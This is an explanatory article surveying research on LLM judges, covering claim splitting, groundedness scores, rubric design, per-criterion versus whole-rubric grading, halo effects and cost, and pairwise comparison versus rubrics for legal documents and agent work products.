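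The researchers measured its performance with macro-F1, which calculates the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each verdict and averages the results, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
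| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Giving each sub-claim its own evidence and a human verdict raised macro-F1 by 0.0625. When every sub-claim came with all the evidence instead, the gain was not statistically significant. Without the human verdicts, the model performed slightly worse than it did on unsplit claims, even when each sub-claim had its own evidence.

A deployed system would have to produce those verdicts itself. When Qwen3-14B did so on a smaller test set, macro-F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. For 1,181 claims from another dataset, MMM-Fact, the researchers had neither human verdicts nor matched evidence, and splitting the claims lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

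Agents that cite a specific tool result for each claim already do some of this matching. A judge can then check the outage report's claim about the 13:50 release against one log entry instead of the whole trace. But the judge relies on the agent to cite the right entry, and a claim that the release caused the outage needs evidence from several places.

### How finely to split

The best size for a claim may depend on the model that checks it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) tested several checking models on claims with different numbers of facts. With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four facts.

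The researchers then trained a small network to decide when to split a claim further, and rewarded it when the checking model became more confident. Compared with earlier ways of splitting, average confidence rose by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy rose by 0.12 on claims from the search assistant PerplexityAI, but did not reliably improve on claims from ChatGPT. Using confidence as the training signal requires no human labels, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

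Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, instead rewarded a splitting model for accurate verdicts and for claims that met a quality checklist. Across six tests, the model produced an average of 8.1 sub-claims per input, and the verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 71.8%. Splitting in the style of FActScore produced 22.9 sub-claims, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and reached 65.5%. Lu and colleagues' method produced only 1.7 sub-claims and reached 65.9%. When that method split long chatbot answers, the checking model caught just 8% of the unsupported ones.

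Much of the improvement over FActScore did not require training. The same base model produced 8.3 sub-claims and reached 69.8% with an existing prompt for extracting verifiable claims with their qualifications intact. Someone building a judge could therefore start with a better prompt and train a splitting model only if the remaining two points were worth the effort.

### One groundedness score for the whole answer

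Scoring an answer as a whole avoids the problems of splitting it into claims, but the score can be very unreliable. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a language model had written from them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria, including groundedness.

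Cochran measured the judges' agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two raters give identical scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. For groundedness it was 0.041. The rank correlation was also close to zero, so the disagreement wasn't just a result of one judge scoring more generously. GPT-5.4 gave the retrieval system the higher average (7.00 against 6.31), while Gemini gave the wiki the higher average (9.69 against 8.15), so the choice of judge determined which system appeared better grounded.

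The sample is small, and Gemini gave the wiki nearly full marks on every criterion, which left little variation to compare. Yet the same two judges reached an ICC of 0.812 on how well the answers connected findings across papers. They could check that criterion by counting, because it required an answer to combine findings from at least two papers. Cochran suggests that concrete definitions make judges more consistent, but four criteria are too few to rule out other explanations.

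A whole-answer score can be reliable when its scale has a precise meaning. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers to benchmark questions from 0 to 1. A score of 1 meant the supplied text supported every factual claim, and 0 meant it supported none. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.96, and an LLM judge's scores correlated with theirs at more than 0.77. The experts were in effect estimating the share of supported claims, though they did not have to list them.

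Agreement on individual answers is stronger evidence that a judge is reliable than matching averages are. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. On a groundedness scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 1.667 and human scores averaged 1.632, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.40.

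Cochran also had GPT-5.4 check the answers claim by claim against the passages each answer cited. GPT-5.4 found support for 40.2% of the wiki's cited claims and 18.9% of the retrieval system's, so the wiki at first looked much better. Two people then labelled a sample of 100 claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but one agreed with GPT-5.4 on only 54 and the other on only 50.

The comparison revealed an error in the scoring script, which had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. This shortened the evidence for 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and for none of the wiki's 241. With the full passages, the order reversed, and GPT-5.4 found support for 53.8% of the retrieval system's claims and 41.5% of the wiki's.

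Even then, GPT-5.4 agreed with one person on only 69 of the 100 claims and with the other on 65, just short of the 70 that Cochran had required in advance. In almost all the remaining disagreements, the people accepted a claim that GPT-5.4 rated partially supported. The two systems were close by the human labels. Both people found support for 78% of the retrieval system's sampled claims, while one found support for 78% of the wiki's and the other for 86%. Rerunning GPT-5.4 would not have revealed the fault in the script, because only 10 to 14% of its verdicts changed between runs.

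## Rubric grading with coarse or fine criteria, in one judge call or many

To grade outage reports with a rubric, the shop has to decide how specific the criteria should be and whether a judge model should grade them all in one call or each in a separate call. A criterion can apply to any outage, such as "the diagnosis is accurate," or only to this one, such as "names the reporting job as the cause." Specific criteria make it easier to tell good answers from bad ones. Separate calls help weak judges, but recent models gain little accuracy from them.

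### General and specific criteria

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria that physicians wrote for it. A criterion might require the answer to mention that iron tablets can upset the stomach. Each is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points

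*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that uses the same formula but raises negative scores to zero. Suppose the shop gives 10 points for naming the true cause, 3 for a way to check the fix and 2 for an exact command. The outage report meets only the last two criteria, so it earns 5 of 15 points, or 33%. If the shop also deducts 8 points for blaming a healthy program, the total is −3 and the score is 0. A judge can apply the 10-point criterion and the penalty only if somebody has already established the cause.

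*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used HealthBench to test how much the specificity of criteria matters. Judge models from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad answer to the same question, using either no rubric, five general criteria (such as accuracy and completeness), 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the physicians' criteria for that question. The judges preferred the good answer most often with the physicians' criteria, and the 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. Coarser criteria produced many ties because the judges often decided that both answers met them.

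The experiment probably exaggerates the advantage of specific criteria. Physicians wrote the good answers, but Dhole produced the bad ones by having a model answer each question while following criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. An answer about knee pain written to satisfy criteria for a vaccination question may be accurate and clear enough to pass general criteria, but it will miss much of what the physicians wanted about knees. The differences between two agents' attempts to explain the same outage would be less obvious.

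Specific criteria also take expert time to write. When Dhole had Qwen3-14B write criteria unaided, they bore little resemblance to the physicians' criteria. They came closer when Dhole first gave the model the criteria for 20 similar questions. A team with records of past outages could try the same method.

A finer scale is another way to break ties. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges score groups of eight answers to medical and scientific questions. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts in all eight settings, but the ratings were not consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two judges, measured accuracy fell in all four of its settings.

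Judges often miss the right level by one. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash rate chatbot replies on four graded criteria, it chose the reference level 38 to 58% of the time, depending on the criterion, and came within one level 85 to 93%. Extra levels are therefore more useful for ranking answers than for deciding whether one report is good enough.

### What a cheap judge needs

With a good rubric, a cheap model can grade as consistently as an expensive one. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had AI models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, most of which came with an official answer. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers at three levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.913, compared with 0.813 for two top-tier models at high effort, GPT-5.6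 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The official answer affected the correlation much more than the criteria and mark levels did. For twelve of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and mark levels but left any official answer in place, and the correlation hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.888 after). Without the official answer, it fell to 0.628 and the judges marked more generously. They could still tell the writers apart on a maths question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between writers' scores shrank to about a third.

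A cheap judge may reliably grade reports on past outages, because engineers have since established the causes. It may still be of little help to an engineer who has to approve a report on a new outage, which has no official answer.

Criteria mattered more in an earlier experiment. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on a varied set of open-ended tasks:

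| What GPT-4o received | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.487 |

The two experiments measured different things. Lin measured whether judges agreed with one another, mostly on questions with a right answer. On an open-ended task, the reference answer is only one of many good ones, so a judge probably needs criteria to know what people value in the others. These criteria need not be elaborate, since Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the lowest and highest of five scores worked about as well as describing all five.

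Under every rubric in Lin's test, the judges scored the six writers' essays about the same. The scores differed by at most 0.04 out of 1, whether the judges had a 26-level scale or no guidance. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human marked the essays, so we can't tell which from this test.

Essays also explain most of the low intraclass correlation (0.466) on six questions without published criteria, four of which were essays. The correlation was low because all the answers received similar marks, which left few differences between answers for the judges to agree on. The judges' scores for any one answer were about as close together as on the questions with detailed rubrics.

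### All criteria in one call, or one call each

In whole-rubric judging, the judge reads the report and all the criteria in one call and returns a verdict on each criterion. In per-criterion judging, it assesses each criterion in a separate call, without seeing the others. Rao and Callison-Burch made per-criterion judging the default in Autorubric so that a judge's view of one criterion would be less likely to influence its verdict on another.

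*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for separate calls. Its judges decided whether a chatbot's response met specific requirements in its instructions. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the response met and its accuracy on those the response failed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion |
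|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons before verdict | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons before verdict | 69.9% | 77.4% |

However, the choice of test cases worked against whole-rubric judging. Four models first judged each full list in one call, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The reference labels came from models that judged the criteria separately, or from two further models that reviewed the first four's reasons. These labels are reasonable, since they matched human verdicts in 85% of a sample. Still, the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary cases.

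Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of judge mattered less with separate calls and written reasons. Three judges estimated how often one model's responses satisfied their instructions. The estimates ranged from 55 to 80% with whole-rubric judging and no reasons, but from 62 to 74% with separate calls and reasons. Because the researchers changed both things at once, separate calls may explain only part of the narrower range.

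On less selective material, the difference in accuracy nearly disappears. Rao and Callison-Burch, who compared LLM judges with the classifier Jev, ran three of the judges both ways on nine sets of human-graded texts. Judging the whole rubric in one call raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On HealthBench answers, no judge's accuracy changed by more than half a point.

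The gains for Luna and Gemini came from one set, essays by learners of English, which both models marked too harshly. Whole-rubric judging made both models a little more lenient, raising Luna's accuracy on those essays from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. On the other eight sets combined, both did worse with the whole rubric by less than a percentage point, which could be due to chance. No text in the comparison had more than ten criteria, so a rubric with dozens might give a different result.

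Many individual verdicts change even when accuracy stays the same. Switching methods changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Part of this is ordinary variation, since repeating the same whole-rubric calls on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12% of their verdicts, respectively. These changes matter little in an average over many reports, but they can mislead a developer who checks the verdict on one criterion in one report.

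Weak judges lose more accuracy when they grade all the criteria together. Zhang and colleagues compared grading criteria together with grading them separately, using GPT-OSS-20B and a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Grading them together reduced accuracy, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. It also made repeated verdicts less consistent in seven of the eight. Accuracy changed less for GPT-OSS-20B.

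When given the whole rubric at once, the small judge accepted more criteria at every position in the list, with much larger increases at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed far less. The small judge's leniency also brought back the ties that specific criteria are supposed to prevent. In one group of science answers, judging the whole rubric at once raised the share of tied pairs from 26% to 64% for the small judge, and from 29% to 36% for GPT-OSS-20B. The shop could test its own judge by shuffling the criteria and counting how many verdicts change.

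### Measuring the halo effect

Separate calls may also reduce the halo effect, and they roughly halved it in Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges. The effect is hard to measure because an essay with excellent grammar often has a strong argument too, so a judge may correctly give it high marks for both. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a judge's grammar and argument scores tend to exceed their predictions on the same essays, the residuals correlate. The residual halo is the average correlation over all pairs of criteria.

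Sunkavalli preregistered a comparison of LLM judges with trained human raters. At first, the LLM judges appeared to show more halo, averaging 0.264 on Brazilian exam essays, compared with 0.148 for human raters on English-language essays. The difference narrowly exceeded the 0.10 that the plan required, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score the English-language essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and the result reversed:

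| | LLM judges, median (range) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First essay set | 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second essay set | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This doesn't establish that people show more halo than LLM judges. The same human raters had a residual halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the LLM judges. A likely reason is that eleven judges outweigh two people in the estimate of an essay's quality, so anything the people noticed and the judges missed counts as human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question open and warns against comparing halo figures between studies that use different essays or statistical models.

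The evidence that separate calls reduce halo is stronger, because it compares the same judges on the same essays. Halo fell for five of the six cheap models tested. But less halo does not guarantee more accurate scores. Luna and Gemini were less accurate on the learners' essays when they judged each criterion separately. Separate calls are most useful when someone will act on the individual scores, for example to decide whether an agent's evidence or its recommendations need more work.

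### What the extra calls cost

In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, per-criterion judging needed 4.9 times as many calls as whole-rubric judging, but the bill rose far less:

| Judge | One call per criterion | Whole rubric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.2 |

Most of the cost was for text the judges generated, and a judge has to reason about each criterion and explain its verdict in either format. Prompt caching also lowered the cost for Luna and DeepSeek, because a vendor charges less for text at the start of a call, such as the standing instructions, if it has recently processed the same text.

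These texts were mostly short, but an agent's trace can be long enough to make separate calls much more expensive than one. Luna's basic input price is 20 cents per million tokens, so reading a trace of 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents. Without caching, reading the trace would cost 60 cents per report if each of 30 criteria had its own call, and 2 cents if one call covered them all. Caching could recover much of the difference if every call began with the trace and ended with the criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the text, so Luna's cache reused almost nothing beyond the standing instructions.

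*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of how large a rubric can become. It asked agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and divided the work into a tree of ever smaller requirements with 8,316 end points, or leaves, about 416 per paper. A judge model graded each leaf separately, and each branch's score was the weighted average of the scores below it. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading one attempt at one paper cost about $66, or 16 cents per leaf. A reduced version, which checked only whether the agent had written the right code, cost about $10 per paper to grade.

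Judging has become cheaper since then. Luna's input price is less than a fifth of o3-mini's at the time, and its output price is roughly a quarter, so a judge that used as many tokens would now cost about $12 to $18 per paper. The cost of writing the leaves is harder to reduce, because the PaperBench team developed each rubric with the paper's authors. ResearcherBench, a test of research agents from the same year, uses only about 14 expert-written criteria per question.

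## Legal documents scored by criteria or compared whole

A judge can also work without criteria by reading two whole reports and picking the better one, which is called pairwise comparison. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they rate one thing by itself. A comparison also lets an expert respond to qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric, such as how persuasive a brief is, but the resulting preference comes without reasons.

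Researchers have rarely tested the two methods against each other, because each defines quality differently and there is no neutral standard to check them against. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having a language model write legal documents that were meant to be better or worse, then checking which method ranked them in the intended order.

### Three levels of the same work

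The 30 tasks came from a private test set that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, compiled in 2024. They include revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and finding contradictions in a set of trial documents. Experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, with 2 to 26 criteria. The rubrics award points for substance, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

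Claude Opus 4.6 did every task at three levels. The prompt differed only in six settings: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. For each document, the researchers gave all six the same value, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". They generated 50 documents per task at each level so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

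The researchers deliberately kept the differences between neighbouring levels small. GPT-5.4 preferred "excellent" documents to "good" ones 69% of the time, and "good" to "intermediate" 67% of the time. Other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, had produced agreement of up to 90%, but might have made the comparisons too easy.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. A method recovers the order of the levels if its results rank "excellent" above "good" and "good" above "intermediate".

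### Why one gap is large and the other modest

Yang and colleagues measured recovery in two ways. For the first, they pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task. The rubric's ordering came from the average score at each level. The ordering for comparisons came from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength, s, chosen to fit the recorded wins and losses:

chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

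A level with twice another's strength should therefore win two out of three comparisons between them. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each ordering and the intended one. With three levels, this is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped and −1 for the reverse order. Random orderings would average 0.

The second measure is a win rate, based on individual judgments. A comparison is right if the lawyer prefers the document from the higher level, and a pair of rubric scores is right if that document has the higher score. Tied scores count as half right.

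| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation, with judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The comparisons were nearly perfect by the first measure, while the rubrics did little better than chance, but by the second measure the comparisons lead by less than 13 points. Most of the difference between the two measures comes from pooling. Each pair of levels on each task had 11 to 23 comparisons, with an average of 17. If each comparison had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time, close to the 91% of pairs that the pooled comparisons put in the right order. At the rubrics' rate of 54.2%, the majority would be right only 64% of the time, and the pooled rubric scores put 57% of pairs in the right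 order.

Adding lawyers would widen the gap. If lawyers judge independently and favor the higher-level document even slightly, enough comparisons will produce the intended order. More rubric scores also produce a steadier result, but they converge on the order the rubric's criteria reward, even if that isn't the intended order.

The pooled figure applies when the online shop ranks two versions of its agent over many outages, and the win rate applies when the shop relies on one person's comparison of two reports. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time, but they were usually reading different documents.

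### What a comparison costs

A comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score. The researchers valued most of the lawyers' time at $125 an hour. At that rate, a comparison cost $4 and a rubric score about $10. Part of the saving arose because lawyers compared all three pairs in a set of three documents, so they had already read both documents by the last comparison. Comparing two unfamiliar documents would presumably take longer.

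Three is also a convenient number because three documents make only three pairs. Ten documents make 45. At the same median times, comparing all 45 pairs would take 86 minutes, while scoring the ten documents with a rubric would take 47. The two methods take equal time at about six documents. With more than that, comparison would be slower than scoring unless the team compared only some of the pairs and estimated the rest with a model such as Bradley–Terry.

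### LLM judges and the longer document

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight LLM judges, and comparisons had the higher win rate for all of them. Five of the eight appear here beside the lawyers:

| Judge | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
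| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs, and the median "excellent" document was about twice as long as its "intermediate" counterpart. Always choosing the longer document would have beaten every judge in the table, so these results don't show that Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the lawyers.

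Length may also have hurt the rubric scores of some LLM judges. GPT-5.4 awarded "excellent" documents more points on average than "intermediate" ones (10.3 versus 9.4), but it also deducted more (3.0 versus 1.9), so their net score was slightly lower (7.3 versus 7.5). Longer documents probably gave it more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions changed the lawyers' scores little, so deductions don't explain why the rubrics worked badly for people.

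To find out how much length had influenced the lawyers, the researchers had twelve of them return and make 300 comparisons between pairs they had seen before. The "excellent" document stayed the same, but Claude lengthened the weaker one until it was longer than the "excellent" one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, a 1,000-word document paired with a 2,000-word one grew to about 3,000 words. The lawyers had preferred the "excellent" document 70.3% of the time before the change, and preferred it 43.7% of the time afterward.

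Yang and colleagues split the original preference into two parts. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, and assume that reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q alone:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points by which the lawyers' preference exceeded chance, or about 66%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%.

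The same model implies a 57.0% win rate for comparisons when neither document has a length advantage. That is only 2.8 points above the rubrics' 54.2%, so length could account for much of the lead. However, the two figures come from different samples, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

A preference for length is also not necessarily a bias, because a legal memo that deals with exceptions and competing interpretations needs more words than one that skips them. The rewritten documents may also have been better than the originals, since a model that has to write another 2,000 words may well add useful analysis. One result suggests that lawyers were not judging by length alone. In the original comparisons, the higher-level document won 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. The researchers suggest that it mattered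 which document was longer, but not by how much.

Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience preferred the higher-level document only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. This is another reason for caution, although the senior group was small. If the levels measured legal quality, we would expect more experienced lawyers to prefer the higher-level document more often.

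### What the rubrics missed

The scores on individual criteria suggest that the rubrics failed because the criteria did not capture the differences between the documents, rather than because lawyers applied them badly. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even between "excellent" and "intermediate" documents, the better one scored higher in only 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

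The criteria were specific to each task, so they should have avoided the ties that general criteria tend to produce. But one model wrote the documents at all three levels from the same instructions and source passages, so they probably cited many of the same clauses and missed many of the same points, and differed more in how far they took the analysis.

A closer look at five of the rubrics supports this. Of their 84 items, 67 matched one of the six qualities that the prompts had varied, but most of those 67 concerned completeness. A document could therefore improve in depth, judgment and handling of ambiguity without earning many more points. Different rubrics might have recovered the order much better, and others can test this on the documents, which the researchers have released.

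The test may also have favoured comparisons, because the researchers relied on an experienced lawyer's overall impression and GPT-5.4's pairwise preferences to check that the levels differed. They did not require the levels to differ on any list of criteria.

The levels were also unrealistic because all six qualities rose and fell together. Real work is more often strong in one respect and weak in another, so the researchers generated more documents with mixed levels and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparisons still did better, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers took part in that experiment.

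Yang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods rather than abandoning rubrics, for instance by giving lawyers the rubric as a guide while they compare documents, or by deriving criteria from their preferences afterwards. A rubric can show that a document left out a filing deadline or invented a case, whereas a preference for one document over another doesn't show its author what to fix. Anyone who has to explain a grade to a client or a regulator can also refer to the verdict on each criterion.

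A comparison also has no pass mark. If both agents in the outage example blamed the payment service, an engineer could prefer the clearer report and still roll back the wrong program. Both reports would fail a criterion that requires them to name the reporting job.

### Criteria taken from a model answer

Criteria did much better in a different legal test. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) evaluated answers to 224 questions about US law, such as what counts as a good excuse for serving a complaint late in Florida. Attorneys had written a gold answer to each question and separated what a good answer must contain from what is merely helpful.

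The researchers' method, DeCE, splits the gold answer and the candidate answer separately. A language model turns the required part of the gold answer into criteria, and recall is the share of these that the candidate meets. The model also lists the candidate's statements, and precision is the share that the gold answer supports. The two combine into a score called F2, which gives recall more weight:

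F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

An answer that meets every criterion but has a precision of 0.42 scores 0.78, compared with 0.59 under the ordinary harmonic mean. Yu and colleagues favoured recall because a gold answer can't list every valid court case, so low precision may only mean that the candidate cited good cases that the attorneys left out.

Writing the criteria took little expert effort. The model produced 979 of them, about four per question. Experts reworded 12%, discarded fewer than 1% and added 2% to cover missing points.

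Four legal experts then judged answers from five language models to 20 of the questions. These are the correlations between several automated methods and the experts' scores, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge or claim extractor:

| Method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| One mark from 0 to 4 for the whole answer | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker, which matches claims in both directions | 0.38 |
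| G-Eval, with general precision and recall scores | 0.42 |
| GPTScore, with general precision and recall scores | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

DeCE probably did better largely because its criteria came from the part of the gold answer that attorneys had marked as essential. Splitting answers into smaller parts doesn't explain its lead on its own, since RAGChecker also splits both answers but treats every claim as equally important, and it hardly improved on the single mark.

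The design of the comparison also favored DeCE. The experts judged how many criteria each answer met and how accurate and relevant its statements were, and the researchers combined these judgments into an F2 score, which is exactly what DeCE estimates. The single mark was an attempt to measure something broader, so DeCE's advantage might have been much smaller if the experts had instead given each answer an overall grade. Only one expert judged each answer, so the experiment can't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

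The separate scores are still useful for diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the five models by the single mark, with 71% of its answers rated excellent. Under DeCE, its answers covered nearly everything required, but their precision was typically about 0.42. A smaller Llama model trained on legal texts was somewhat more precise, at about 0.50, but left more out. Results also varied by state. Answers about Ohio law had an average recall of 0.98, while answers about Minnesota law were weak on both precision and recall, so a law firm might send Minnesota questions to a human first.

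*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports a similar advantage for a method that needs no gold answer. An LLM judge splits a legal answer into self-contained "Legal Data Points", checks whether each is correct and relevant, and looks for missing ones. Its scores followed expert evaluations more closely than scores from several other methods. Splitting answers this way also helped human reviewers agree with one another.

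### Why both results can be right

Yang and colleagues found that rubrics worked less well than comparisons, and Yu and colleagues found that criteria worked better than a single mark. These results are compatible because the studies compared criteria with different alternatives. Comparisons and single marks both treat a document as a whole, but a judge giving a single mark has no second document to measure it against. Thurstone's observation suggests that this is harder. Neither experiment tested DeCE's criteria against pairwise comparisons.

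The two tests also used different material. A question about Florida procedure has a core of required information, and answers from five models will include different amounts of it, which graders can count using criteria. The documents in the other test came from one model and differed largely in qualities that are hard to list. Lin's exam graders likewise relied far more on the official answer than on the criteria.

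The shop could write gold answers for past outages with a known cause and take criteria from them, as DeCE does. When nobody has yet explained an outage, the shop may only be able to compare two reports on it, and it should check that its judges aren't just choosing the longer one.

### Finished work against a professional's

Comparison can provide a pass mark if every pair includes work that a client has already accepted. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects such as floor plans, animated advertisements and 3D models of jewellery. Human judges compare the AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

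The Center, which runs the index with Scale Labs, tried to replace its human judges with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the agent's pass mark until the results for four earlier models matched the human judges' results, then applied it to two newer models.

| | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
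| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked both new models well above the old ones, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, so it could help track progress from one generation to the next. But it would be useless for approving single projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted only 6.25%. Even if it passed every project they accepted, about 65% of its approvals would be mistakes.

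The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors mainly to the difficulty of inspecting the work. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while the 3D model meant to produce it was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaw, and agents are still weak at operating such software. The judge in this test assessed whole projects, but scoring them by criteria would not have helped unless the judge also opened the file.

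For *How close is AI to taking my job*, the research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. The researcher Anson Ho counted a task as completed only if the result was good enough to use in practice. An article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable at first, but it had so many stylistic and factual problems that Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. This pass-or-fail standard is easy to interpret, but it gives an almost usable article the same grade as a hopeless one.

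Epoch's later tests give partial credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored models on a rubric that reflects what Epoch expects of its employees, and the top two models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded results for six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

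A rubric average measures how much of the expected work a model did, but not whether Epoch could use the result. A model could average 65% by doing about two thirds of every task and finishing none of them.

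## Deep research reports and the stability of their scores

A deep research agent takes an open question, runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. A typical question is why the temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol, took on such different meanings in different countries. Two good reports could cover different countries and disagree about the causes, so a grader has no single right answer to check them against. Length also varies greatly between agents, from an average of 630 words to almost 9,000 among the 16 that *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared.

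Benchmarks for these agents exist mainly to rank them. LLM judges that often disagree about individual criteria can still produce nearly the same ranking, because many of their errors average out. It is harder to show that this ranking is correct than to show that the judges agree on it.

### From a few marks to hundreds of criteria

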